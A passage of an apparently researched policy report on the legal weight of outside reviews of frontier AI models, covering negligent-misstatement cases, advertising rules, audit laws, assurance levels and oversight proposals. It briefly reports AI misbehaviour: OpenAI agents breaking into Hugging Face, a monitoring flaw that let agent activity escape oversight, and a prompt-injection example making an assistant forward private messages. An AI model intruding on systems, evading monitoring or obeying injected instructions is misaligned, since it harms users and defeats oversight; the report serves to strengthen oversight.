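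Caparo v Dickman (1990) narrowed the group of people who can sue. Caparo took over a company called Fidelity, partly because its audited accounts showed a profit of £1.3 million. Caparo alleged that Fidelity had lost more than £400,000 and that the auditors had been careless. The House of Lords ruled that the auditors owed Caparo no duty in any case, because their report was meant to help shareholders supervise the company, not to help investors decide whether to buy it. A claimant generally has to show the defendant knew that the statement would reach the claimant or an identifiable group in connection with a particular kind of transaction, and that the recipients would probably rely on it.

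American law varies by state, but many courts follow section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of the law. Under section 552, someone who carelessly supplies false information in the course of business is liable only to the limited group of people they intend to guide, or know their client intends to guide, and only for losses from the kind of transaction the information was meant to influence. California, where most of the large American developers are based, adopted this approach in Bily v. Arthur Young (1992), a case brought by investors who had relied on an audit of the computer maker Osborne.

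Judges draw these limits because a written statement can reach anybody. Benjamin Cardozo warned in 1931 that careless auditors could otherwise face liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class".

Suppose a bank reads in a report on a private evaluator's website that a model rarely sabotaged its tasks in tests. The bank buys the model, and an agent running on it later deletes customer records. The bank would probably lose a claim against the evaluator, because the evaluator did not know about the bank. A warning in the report not to rely on it would weaken the claim further. The evaluator's statement may also have been true, since a model that behaves well in three days of tests can still behave badly a year later.

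The bank would have a much stronger case if the developer had told the evaluator that this bank would use the report to decide on a contract, and the evaluator had agreed and then miscounted the failures. An evaluator therefore takes on more legal risk by writing a comfort letter for a named customer than by publishing the same findings for everyone.

Courts do not always uphold disclaimers. In Smith v Eric S Bush (1990), a surveyor valued a modest house for a lender, knowing that the buyer would probably rely on the valuation. The House of Lords held that the surveyor's disclaimer was unreasonable and therefore had no effect. It left open whether the same would apply to expensive or commercial property, where buyers can more easily pay for their own survey. A bank with a security team is more like those buyers than like the buyer of a modest house.

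### Suing a certifier

Certifiers invite the public to rely on them, so courts have been more willing to let outsiders sue them. In Hanberry v. Hearst (1969), a woman slipped on her kitchen floor while wearing new shoes that carried the seal of *Good Housekeeping*, a Hearst magazine. She alleged that the shoes were dangerously slippery and that Hearst had tested them carelessly or not at all. The magazine had told readers that it satisfied itself that the products it advertised were good. A California appeal court allowed her claim for negligent misrepresentation to proceed because Hearst had encouraged shoppers to trust its seal and profited from that trust. The court did not decide whether Hearst had been careless.

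The woman in Hanberry suffered a physical injury, whereas the claimants in Hedley Byrne and Caparo lost only money. Courts are generally more willing to find a duty of care when a careless statement leads to physical injury. A patient harmed by a hospital's AI system might therefore win a claim even though the hospital would lose one over its own financial losses. The patient would still have to connect the harm to the review, which would be difficult if the reviewer had examined only the model's hacking skills.

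The breast implant litigation against TÜV Rheinland, a German company, concerned a certifier with an official role. TÜV Rheinland had approved the quality system of the French company PIP under European law on medical devices. PIP secretly filled implants with cheap industrial silicone, and TÜV Rheinland argued that PIP had deceived it too. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that such a certifier has no general duty to make surprise inspections or test the devices itself, but must act if it has evidence that a device may break the rules. The court left the question of when patients could claim compensation to national law.

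National courts then reached different results. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected one patient's claim in 2017 but accepted in 2020 that a certifier of this kind can in principle be liable to patients. The Paris Court of Appeal found in 2021 that TÜV had been negligent. Even though a certificate had been issued, patients had to litigate for years over what the certifier should have checked.

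These cases offer little help to someone who relied on a typical AI review. METR and Apollo do not sell a seal, and neither has a legal role in protecting AI users like the one European law gave TÜV in protecting patients. An evaluator could come closer to Hearst's position by licensing a "safety tested" badge for developers to use in advertisements.

### Suing a government institute

Under Section 5(c) of Executive Order 14409, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States, its officials "or any other person". A buyer therefore can't sue CAISSI for failing to carry out the order properly, or use the order against a developer or private evaluator. The buyer keeps any rights under other laws, but those laws don't help much.

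Nobody can sue the US government for damages without its consent. In the Federal Tort Claims Act, Congress consented to many kinds of negligence claims but excluded those arising from misrepresentation. In United States v. Neustadt (1961), the buyers of a house had relied on a careless federal appraisal, and the Supreme Court held that this exclusion blocked their claim. A buyer who relied on a careless statement by CAISI about a model would face the same obstacle.

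Federal certification does not guarantee a remedy either. In 1984, the Supreme Court rejected claims that federal officials had been negligent in certifying an airliner that later caught fire. Congress had kept the government's immunity for policy judgements, and the court held that these included decisions about how closely to inspect a manufacturer's work.

British public bodies do not have the same blanket protection from misstatement claims, but a claim against AISI would still be weak. In Yuen Kun Yeu v Attorney-General of Hong Kong (1987), depositors lost their money in a company that an official had registered. The Privy Council, whose rulings carry weight in English courts, held that the official owed them no duty and that they could not reasonably treat registration as a guarantee that the company was sound. AISI has gone further than that official by stating publicly that it does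 not certify models or vouch for the accuracy of its feedback.

### Whether a developer may advertise the review

A developer may generally tell customers about a review if the statement is true and no confidentiality agreement forbids it. The legal risk comes from implying that the reviewer approved the model. American law already has specific rules on implied approval in at least two fields.

The warning on the cover of Anthropic's S-1 comes from section 23 of the Securities Act of 1933. A company that sells shares to the public must register them with the Securities and Exchange Commission, whose staff may review the filing. Section 23 forbids anyone from telling a prospective buyer that registration amounts to approval.

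The second, 21 CFR 807.97, applies to medical devices. The manufacturer of a moderate-risk device usually notifies the Food and Drug Administration before selling it, and the agency decides whether the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A favourable decision "does not in any way denote official approval". A manufacturer that uses the decision to create an impression of official approval misbrands the device, which is an offence.

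Under the device rule, a manufacturer may not present the agency's decision as approval, even though that decision determines whether the device may go on sale. A developer has even less basis for presenting a voluntary test as approval. But AI seems to have no equivalent federal rule, and Executive Order 14409 does not address how developers may describe a government review.

California has adopted part of such a rule. SB 813, a law on organisations that assess AI risks, requires the state to publish a prominent statement that its criteria do not amount to an endorsement of any AI system or model (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors, requires a similar statement about registration (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Unlike section 23, neither law specifically forbids developers to imply an endorsement in their advertising.

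Illinois has a broader ban on misleading claims, but only about extreme risks. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) prohibits a frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A catastrophic risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. The ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act contains a similar ban.

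A developer that falsely claimed a federal review had found its model unable to help with biological weapons could therefore break the Illinois law. Falsely claiming that the same review had confirmed the model's accuracy in preparing tax returns could break general consumer law instead.

In the United States, the main general law is section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans deceptive practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asks whether a claim or omission is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision. It looks at the overall impression, so a literally true statement can be deceptive. For example, "Tested by the US government before release" might be acceptable in a system card that explains the tests, but it would be much riskier beside an official-looking badge and the heading "Safe for your business".

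The FTC has acted against a misleading seal before. In 2014 it accused TRUSTe, the privacy certifier, of failing more than 1,000 times to carry out annual checks it had promised, and TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000. The FTC could compare that specific promise with TRUSTe's records, but a vague claim such as "extensive external testing" would be harder to prove false.

European consumer law is more direct. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive lists practices that are always unfair, including claiming that a public or private body has approved or endorsed a product when it has not. Britain has a similar rule. Neither mentions AI, but a developer that told consumers AISI had approved its chatbot would plainly risk breaking these rules. Both rules protect consumers, so a company buying a model would usually have to rely on its contract or on other laws about misleading statements.

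The Illinois Act may also make false claims easier to detect. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of how much third-party evaluators took part in its catastrophic risk assessments, along with the results. A buyer could compare that summary with a salesperson's account.

### Evidence of care and legal shields

A developer sued for negligence can offer a review as evidence of care. The court weighs it alongside the other evidence, including what the reviewers missed and what the developer did with their advice. A legal shield is much stronger, because it blocks a claim or penalty even if the other evidence is bad for the developer.

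American medical device law has examples of both. In Medtronic v. Lohr (1996), a patient sued over a pacemaker part that had gone through the notification process described above. The Supreme Court let her claims proceed, noting that this process mainly concerned equivalence to older devices. But in Riegel v. Medtronic (2008), the device had passed the much more demanding premarket approval process, and the Court held that federal law barred the main claims. The Court noted that the agency spent an average of about 1,200 hours on a full approval, compared with 20 hours on a notification.

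The crucial legal difference was that full approval imposed specific federal safety requirements, which state courts could not contradict. A voluntary AI review imposes no such requirements, so a developer could hardly use the Riegel argument to avoid a lawsuit, even if the review took 1,200 hours.

The newer AI laws mostly require audits and reviews or treat them as evidence. None of the laws in the table blocks an injured person's claim for damages.

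| Law or code | Effect on regulators | Effect on a claim for damages |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | No exemption from other rules | A qualifying audit is relevant but doesn't settle the case |
| California AB 1405 | Regulates auditors | No defence for the audited company |
| Illinois SB 315 | Missing a required audit can lead to a penalty | No new right to sue, but existing rights continue |
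| EU Code of Practice | Following it helps a developer show compliance with the AI Act | No immunity |
| EU AI Act, Article 57 | Good-faith participation can prevent fines | The developer stays liable for damage |

### California's audit laws

The drafting history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an early version of the bill would have given developers much more protection. Private bodies approved by the state would have certified AI models. If a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise.

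Supporters could argue that such a presumption would encourage developers to submit their models to serious review. But it would also have made lenient certifiers more attractive, since the legal benefit would come from the certificate. Because today's tests are weak, the legislature was probably right to drop the presumption. Under the final law, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, an audit performed to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that an AI system caused harm.

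That wording could help either side. A developer could show that it paid for a careful audit and fixed what the auditor found, while an injured person could show that the auditor identified the flaw that caused the injury and the developer released the model anyway. If Anthropic had released the snapshot of Claude Opus 4 that Apollo advised against deploying, Apollo's report would have been valuable evidence for anyone the model harmed.

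The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, describes the scheme as voluntary and says it takes effect on 1 January. However, the state has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for the organisations that will assess AI risks. Until it identifies standards, no audit can meet the law's condition. A court could still consider an ordinary METR or Apollo report under the general rules of evidence.

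Under AB 1405, from 1 January 2029 only registered auditors may conduct a "covered AI audit", meaning one that checks the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. Most tests of an unreleased model's abilities would fall outside that definition. An auditor's report must describe anything within the audit's scope that the auditor did not assess, and any important gaps in access or evidence. If a developer later called the audit comprehensive, that report could be used against it.

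AB 1405 also bars auditors from evaluating systems they materially helped to design, although they are supposed to suggest fixes for the faults they find. It therefore allows more advice than the rules for product certifiers do. But the auditor gives the report to the audited company, and the law does not require the company to publish it.

### Mandatory audits in Illinois

The Illinois governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Illinois was the third state to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, after California and New York, and the first to require independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028 for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

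The auditor examines whether the company has substantially complied with the Act's section on managing catastrophic risk, including whether it has followed its own published safety framework. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Outsiders should therefore learn more from an Illinois audit than from most voluntary reviews, but they will learn about the company's procedures rather than whether a particular model is safe.

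A developer that skips the audit can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the Illinois attorney general can seek these penalties. The Act leaves duties and remedies under other laws intact, so a favourable audit does not stop an injured person from suing for negligence.

The Act lets a developer comply by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that Illinois has designated as equivalent. To qualify, the document must cover the reporting of serious incidents and require independent third-party audits. Executive Order 14409 calls for neither, so its voluntary process does not appear to meet those conditions. A developer therefore couldn't use a CAISI review in place of the Illinois audit.

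### European codes and sandboxes

The EU published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree that qualified independent evaluators will normally test the most capable models, those with systemic risk (roughly, risk large enough to affect the whole EU market). They also agree to give those evaluators adequate access, information and time.

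A signatory is exempt from using outside evaluators if it can show that the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. It can also proceed without them if it searched early and found nobody suitable, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. A buyer therefore can't assume that outsiders tested a model because its developer signed the code.

Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act lets developers rely on the code to show that they meet their legal duties. The code states that following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". An outside evaluation may help a developer in its dealings with the European Commission, which enforces these duties, but the Commission can still find a violation.

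Article 57 of the AI Act comes closer to giving developers legal protection. It covers regulatory sandboxes, in which developers test AI systems under a public authority's supervision before putting them on the market. At the end, the authority writes an exit report on the developer's activities and their results. Officials and certifiers who later check whether the system complies with the Act must take this report positively into account, to speed up the assessment.

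Authorities cannot fine a developer for breaking the AI Act while in a regulatory sandbox if it followed the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith. The developer remains liable for any damage its experiments cause to other people. AISI and METR do not review frontier models in such a sandbox, and their reviews give the developer no protection from fines.

Evidence of care is also less useful where the law does not require proof of negligence. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Under it, someone injured by a defective AI product will not have to prove that the developer was careless. A favourable review might help the developer argue that the product wasn't defective, but proof of reasonable care would not be enough.

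### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

The White House Accord of September 2026 rests on a public document called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The Cato Institute summarises its four commitments:

1. The company sets up "robust internal controls" to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour.
2. It gives an internal team the power to make sure those controls work.
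3. It hires an external auditor to assess how well it has carried out the first two commitments.
4. It appoints an independent committee of its board to oversee the team and consider the auditor's reports.

The external auditor examines the company's controls rather than testing a model before release, so a company could pass the audit and still release a model with a dangerous flaw that its controls missed. Companies also choose their own auditors, who need no government licence. The Cato Institute sees this as a way to avoid the problems of government licensing, but the Gujarat experiment is a reason to worry about auditors who depend on the companies they examine.

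The Cato Institute reports an argument that the commitments have legal force because they are public. If a company promises to hire an auditor and does not, the FTC could treat the promise as deceptive. The argument is sound within limits, since the FTC has long brought cases against companies that broke their published privacy promises, even when no law required those promises.

The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement under section 5. It usually obtains an order first and seeks penalties if the company violates that order. Facebook, for example, settled charges over broken privacy promises in 2011 and paid a $5 billion penalty in 2019 for violating the resulting order. AI models change so quickly that a penalty eight years later would do little for the people who had relied on the promise.

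It is easy to check whether a company has hired an auditor, but the Cato Institute asks who would decide whether its controls are "robust". Without agreed criteria, the FTC would have trouble proving that weak controls broke the promise. It might also hesitate to sue companies over an arrangement the president had negotiated with them.

The Joint Commitment does not settle whether a favourable audit protects a company from government action, so a company should not rely on one for that protection. It also does not settle whether the government could respond to an unfavourable audit with export controls like those it used against Anthropic. Both questions are part of the wider dispute over whether voluntary review has become a form of licensing.

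The commitments could still influence private lawsuits. The Cato Institute suggests that courts might come to treat them as the industry's standard of care, which could also affect developers that never signed. A developer without an external auditor would then have to explain why it had not done what its largest competitors do. *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026) warns that developers who decline federal testing could face criticism if a released model later harms national security.

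However, following industry practice would not guarantee a good defence. In The T.J. Hooper (1932), an American appeal court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for having no working radios to receive storm warnings, although most tug owners did not supply radios. The court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. If a court found that three days of outside testing was plainly too little for a powerful model, a developer could not escape liability just by showing that its competitors also allowed three days.

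## How to request, give and report advice without misleading

Developers and reviewers can prevent most misleading claims about a review by agreeing on its terms before testing begins. After a disappointing result, the developer has a reason to narrow the scope or keep the report private, and the reviewer has little leverage to object.

### What the developer settles before testing starts

The agreement should name the exact checkpoint and list the safeguards, tools and standing instructions that go with it. If training will continue during the review, the developer should promise either to give the reviewers the final version or to publish a list of what changed.

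The scope should be a question that tests can answer. "Is the model safe?" is too broad, but "How often can a skilled attacker get past the biological safeguards in 40 hours?" would work. Brundage and colleagues recommend pre-registration, which means writing down the questions, measures and criteria for success before anyone sees a result. They would let the reviewer choose the methods, and widen the inquiry if something unexpected turns up. They also want developers to promise not to keep or train on the test material without the reviewer's consent, because a model that has seen the questions will get misleading scores the next time.

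The publication terms should cover who publishes, by what date, and what the developer may remove. A workable rule is for the reviewer to publish its findings within a fixed period, whatever they are, but withhold the details of an exploitable flaw until the developer fixes it or a deadline passes. The developer can correct factual errors in the draft and publish a reply.

Charnock and colleagues mention exit clauses, which would let a developer withdraw before the findings appear. Such a clause might persuade a nervous developer to take part, but would also let it suppress an alarming report. If the developer insists on the clause, the reviewer should keep the right to announce a withdrawal.

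### What the reviewer states

A reviewer's public statement should cover five things:

1. what the developer asked it to find out, and who chose and paid it;
2. what it saw, including the version, the safeguards, the number of days and the number of attempts;
3. what it concluded, how confident it is, and whether the conclusion rests on its own tests or on information from the developer;
4. what it did not examine, and why;
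5. when the statement lapses.

Readers can learn a lot from the reason for a gap. If the reviewer ran out of time, the gap is no cause for suspicion, but a developer that refused to show its incident records may have something to hide. Brundage and colleagues think auditors should draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without good reason, as financial auditors do. A reviewer in a voluntary review can at least report the refusal and the developer's explanation.

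A reviewer's conclusion can stop being valid even if nobody retrains the model. Suppose a reviewer tests a chat assistant in March, and in May the developer lets the same model read web pages and send email. An attacker can now hide instructions in a web page and get the assistant to forward private messages, which was impossible in March. Brundage and colleagues call such changes configuration drift. They want reviewers to specify the version, safety settings and type of deployment each conclusion depends on, and they want the conclusion to expire automatically when any of these changes materially.

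People in the field have not agreed on how much a model must change before a reviewer's statement about it no longer applies. A reviewer can avoid much of that argument by listing the changes that would make the statement invalid, such as a new tool, a looser filter or further training, and by adding an expiry date.

### What the outsider asks for

A buyer should ask for the reviewer's own statement rather than the supplier's summary of it. If the supplier can't provide one, the buyer should write "reviewed, findings not seen" in the file, because colleagues could more easily mistake a ticked box for a finding about safety. The buyer should also ask whether the reviewers tested the version being offered, since developers sometimes make special versions for particular customers, with different safeguards from the public one.

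The buyer still needs its own checks. A travel insurer that wants a model to sort claims could run it on 300 claims that its staff have already settled, study the errors, and keep a person in charge of the expensive cases. The insurer should repeat the trial when the model changes. The contract therefore needs to require the supplier to report changes, or the insurer may not notice that the reviewer's statement no longer applies.

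A simpler step for journalists and officials is to name the subject of the review whenever they mention it. Writing "tested for cyber misuse" instead of "tested" adds only three words and prevents the most common misunderstanding, that the review covered other risks too.

### A misleading launch sentence and a sound one

Imagine that a developer is launching a model called Larch 3, which an outside firm, Harrow Labs, has reviewed. The marketing department writes:

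> Before launch, Larch 3 passed rigorous independent safety testing by world-class experts, and we acted on all of their feedback.

A sound replacement would link to Harrow's report and might read:

> Harrow Labs, which we chose and paid, tested a near-final version of Larch 3 for ten working days in March. It tested only whether the model would help with cyber attacks or biological weapons. Harrow got past our safeguards in 14 of 200 attempts. We then changed the safeguards, and Harrow repeated those 14 attempts on the release version, where 2 still worked. Harrow did not check accuracy, privacy or performance in any particular job, and does not say that Larch 3 is safe. We could remove confidential details from its report but not its conclusions. These results apply to version 3.0 with default safeguards until we change either one or until 30 September, whichever comes first.

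| Misleading version | Replacement | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| "passed" | 14 successes in 200 attempts | Harrow had no pass mark, so the model could neither pass nor fail |
| "rigorous" | Ten working days and 200 attempts | Readers can judge the effort for themselves |
| "independent", "world-class experts" | The firm's name, and who chose and paid it | Readers can look up its record and allow for its ties to the developer |
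| "safety testing" | Two dangers covered, several subjects left out | A buyer might otherwise assume that Harrow had checked for wrong answers |
| "Larch 3" | A near-final version first, then the release version | Only the repeat of the 14 attacks applies directly to the product on sale |
| "acted on all of their feedback" | Two attacks still work | The developer did act, but the action did not fully succeed |
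| No word on editing | What the developer could remove | Readers know that the developer could not cut a bad conclusion |
| No word on expiry | Version, settings and date | A reader in October can see that the results are out of date |

The developer must not cite the retest as evidence that attacks now succeed only 1% of the time (2 in 200). Harrow repeated only the attacks that the developer had just tried to block, so the retest does not measure how often new ones would succeed.

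A hundred-word statement is too long for a headline, and other writers will shorten it. The developer should therefore also supply a short version that includes the main limit, such as "Harrow Labs tested Larch 3 for cyber and biological misuse and found weaknesses, two of which remain." Harrow should approve both versions before the developer publishes them.

If the reviewer is a government body and the findings are secret, the developer has less to report and could write: "A US government centre tested a version of this model for cyber capabilities. We may not publish the results, so please do not treat the test as evidence that the model is safe." A company that thinks this statement is too weak to publish should not mention the review in its advertising.

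### The four AI Assurance Levels

The Harrow statement honestly describes a fairly shallow review. For stronger reviews, Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. A high level does not mean a company is safe, because auditors could conclude with high assurance that its safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditors can see | Rough cost |
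|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through an API, with safety filters on and off; some internal documents | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Samples of training logs and data; decision and incident records; staff from several departments | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Every model, including its inner workings; all training data; any process or decision | Several million dollars a year |
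| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | As at AAL-3, plus tamper-evident records and short-notice visits to physical sites | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, the auditors run their own tests for dangerous abilities, make limited attacks on the safeguards and interview a few key staff. They can find abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents. They would typically conclude that they had found no evidence in three weeks that the system could reliably help with novel cyber attacks. They largely trust the company's statements, so they would miss a system it had not mentioned. Brundage and colleagues concede that people in some other fields would not call work at this level an audit. A supplier that advertises a model as "audited" based on AAL-1 is therefore using the word loosely.

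At AAL-2, the auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They rerun a sample of the company's own tests, which can show that it picked out its best results. They use statistical tests to check that the audited model is the same one customers use. They also read the records of release decisions and ask staff how those decisions were really made. They might conclude that the company followed its own release procedure for a particular model. The auditors can detect sloppiness in the areas they sample, but not problems elsewhere or a determined effort to hide something.

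An AAL-3 audit has no fixed end. Auditors watch major training runs and launches as they happen, and they can examine anything that worries them. Someone other than the company pays them. An oversight body reads their full reports and can inspect their work. At this level most concealment should fail, although a company that had tampered with the monitoring equipment might still succeed.

AAL-4 would satisfy someone who assumes the company will cheat if it can. Several teams that share no suppliers or staff would check each other's findings, test a sample of the computer chips for tampering and offer rewards to whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues intend it for uses such as an agreement between the United States and China, where neither side would accept the other's word.

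In January 2026 they thought only AAL-1 was achievable immediately. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year, AAL-3 possibly in early 2027 and AAL-4 possibly in late 2027, with quick and significant investment. The last two dates look optimistic, because they depend on tools for tracking computing power that nobody has yet used at this scale. They recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

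The higher levels cover the whole company because a sound finding about one model can mislead people about the rest of the company. A developer may protect its flagship model well but give one large customer a version with weaker safeguards. It may run a secure public service but leave its internal servers exposed. A thief who copied the model from those servers could run it without the safeguards the reviewers tested.

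A buyer of a single product does not need most of this. The buyer mainly needs to know whether the developer reported its tests fairly and whether the tested model is the one on sale, and AAL-2 would be enough for that. AAL-3 is more useful to regulators and to investors with a large stake in the developer.

### Embedded assessments

The assurance levels describe how much confidence an audit can support. Embedded assessments are a way to get the access the higher levels require. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators work inside the developer, usually in its offices, with access like that of employees who do similar risk assessments. They can question engineers, attend meetings and inspect the systems staff actually use.

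In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents working inside the company, and found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about. One of them caused the system to misclassify some agents' activity, so that activity was much less likely to be monitored. METR considered this flaw very hard to spot without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so a reviewer who only sent questions to the model would almost certainly have missed it.

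The second assessment investigated how OpenAI's agents had come to break into Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, worked on it at OpenAI for six days in July and August 2026. The records they received were incomplete, so they asked for a fuller set, which is easier to do on site. But they couldn't question the model involved or inspect the relevant infrastructure data directly. There was also so much material that they had to give a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

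Both assessments were narrower than a general inspection. METR's pilot had a single evaluator and covered part of one monitoring system, and the work at OpenAI covered one incident. After either, a developer could truthfully announce that "independent evaluators worked inside our company", and most readers would imagine something much broader. An embedded assessment therefore needs the reviewer's five-part statement as much as a short test does.

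Charnock and colleagues recommend a broader arrangement in which evaluators would work continuously and examine at least how the company monitors its internal agents, what those agents can access, and whether its models behave as intended throughout training. The evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter. A named senior employee would be responsible for the company's response, and serious unresolved concerns would go to the board or a similar body. The company would publish which recommendations it intended to adopt and later report its progress. Outsiders would then have a regular record of what happened to the advice, which pre-release reviews almost never provide.

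Practice is moving unevenly in this direction. OpenAI's first assessments do not cover whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has promised a lasting arrangement. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that embedded evaluators are already working with the company.

Developers worry most about their secrets. An evaluator working on site may overhear a conversation about an unannounced project or learn how engineers approach a hard problem. The usual protections are supervised rooms, company laptops, logs of everything the evaluator opens, and a waiting period before joining a competitor. Charnock and colleagues argue that an evaluator under these rules could in some respects be a smaller risk than an employee, who may be free to leave for a competitor. They also argue that on-site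 work can be safer than remote testing, because the developer doesn't have to send credentials for a sensitive system over the internet.

Evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for a year may start to adopt the company's views. Rotating the evaluators would help, but each newcomer would need time to learn the systems, and few people have the skills.

### Proposals to replace or back up voluntary advice

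Even a model agreement depends on the developer's willingness to sign it. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, in *Guardrails for growth* (HC 689, 18 November 2026), therefore wants Parliament to make parts of the process compulsory. The report identifies ten gaps in British safeguards, three of which bear directly on pre-release review: no legal power to obtain access to models, no independent verification of safety claims, and no required evidence of safety before release. The committee praises AISI's work but points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety.

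The committee's remedy is an AI Safety and Security Bill, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. A new regulator, separate from AISI, could require independent checks of a developer's claims and delay or prohibit a launch. Developers of high-risk systems would have to support their safety claims with evidence, give evaluators meaningful access, and have a system reassessed after any material change. Ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, AISI would supply technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the rules. This division would let AISI keep advising developers without also having to punish them.

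Pre-release evidence matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download them and the developer can't recall the copies. If a model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can still repair a flaw for everyone after release.

The plan's main weakness is that most leading developers are based in the United States or China and, as the committee acknowledges, are beyond Britain's jurisdiction. A British regulator could make access to a model a condition of selling it in Britain. But the developer might then launch late there or not at all, and the US government could object to sharing an unreleased model, as it did in September.

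The British government does not appear to have replied formally to the committee. It normally has two months to answer a select committee, so a reply would be due in January 2027. Asked in April about compulsory independent assessments, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said that the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, criticised that approach for putting the responsibility on users rather than designers and leaving regulators unable to test a model before release. There was still no government bill that month, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

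The tone had changed by 30 November, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham told senior MPs that independent experts must be able to check how developers manage risks. This is one of four "guardrails" he wants countries to agree on during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. AISI will publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. But the statement does not include the access powers that the committee wants.

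Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led standards body in July. Business Standard reports that developers would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and that he suggested sharing could later become mandatory. Tests would cover cybersecurity, biological threats and agents that try to get around their safeguards, with updates every quarter. The rules would apply to open and closed models from any country, but would exempt less capable models from startups and universities.

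The 30 days match the maximum in Executive Order 14409, but the scope is wider than the order's cyber benchmark. Regular updates would also help, because tests go out of date quickly. However, 30 days allows for an AAL-1 audit at most, which is enough time to test one model but not to learn much about how the company operates.

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, would amend the executive order instead of replacing it. In its October proposal, Mingyan Liu objects that the director of the NSA both helps to set the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. She would bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors between the developers and the agencies. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they don't depend on AI companies for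 money because their contracts restrict outside work. The agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would publish criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" who get models early.

This proposal is the easiest to adopt and would probably reduce errors in a classified process, but it would do less for outsiders. The research centres depend on the government even if they don't depend on developers, and the test results would presumably stay secret. Published criteria would let a hospital or a bank see whether it could become a trusted partner, but not whether the model is any good. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) also proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators, so that developers would no longer pick and pay them.

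| Proposal | Must developers take part? | Who would examine the model? | Main gain for an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commons committee | Yes, for high-risk systems | Independent evaluators, with a regulator behind them | Someone other than the developer could stop a launch |
| Hassabis | Not at first | A US-led standards body | Common tests for every frontier model |
| Federation of American Scientists, on the order | No | Federally funded research centres | Public criteria for early access |
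| Amodei | Yes | Government bodies or licensed firms | Testing would also cover internal use |
| California expert panel | Yes | Licensed auditors | The state might assign the auditor |

The last two proposals also appeared in November. Amodei's is unusual because it would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successors. This would give reviewers time to act before the riskiest internal use begins. InfoCom reports that Anthropic itself plans to try a wait of only 14 days, which is too short for most reviews above AISI's standard tier.

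California Governor Newsom's expert panel wants the state to set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The panel also suggests that officials consider assigning auditors to companies, as in the Gujarat experiment. The state could enforce this on developers that would withdraw from a voluntary review, but the legislature would have to pass a law first.

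### Frank advice and public findings

Making reviews formal and public could make them worse. A developer that expects an embarrassing report has a reason to invite fewer reviewers, show them less and answer their questions through lawyers. Reviewers may also replace a blunt warning with a statement they can defend in court. Charnock and colleagues accept that voluntary embedded assessments could expose well-meaning companies to legal and reputational harm, while companies that decline them avoid it. They cite the bank Capital One, which a federal court ordered to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach.

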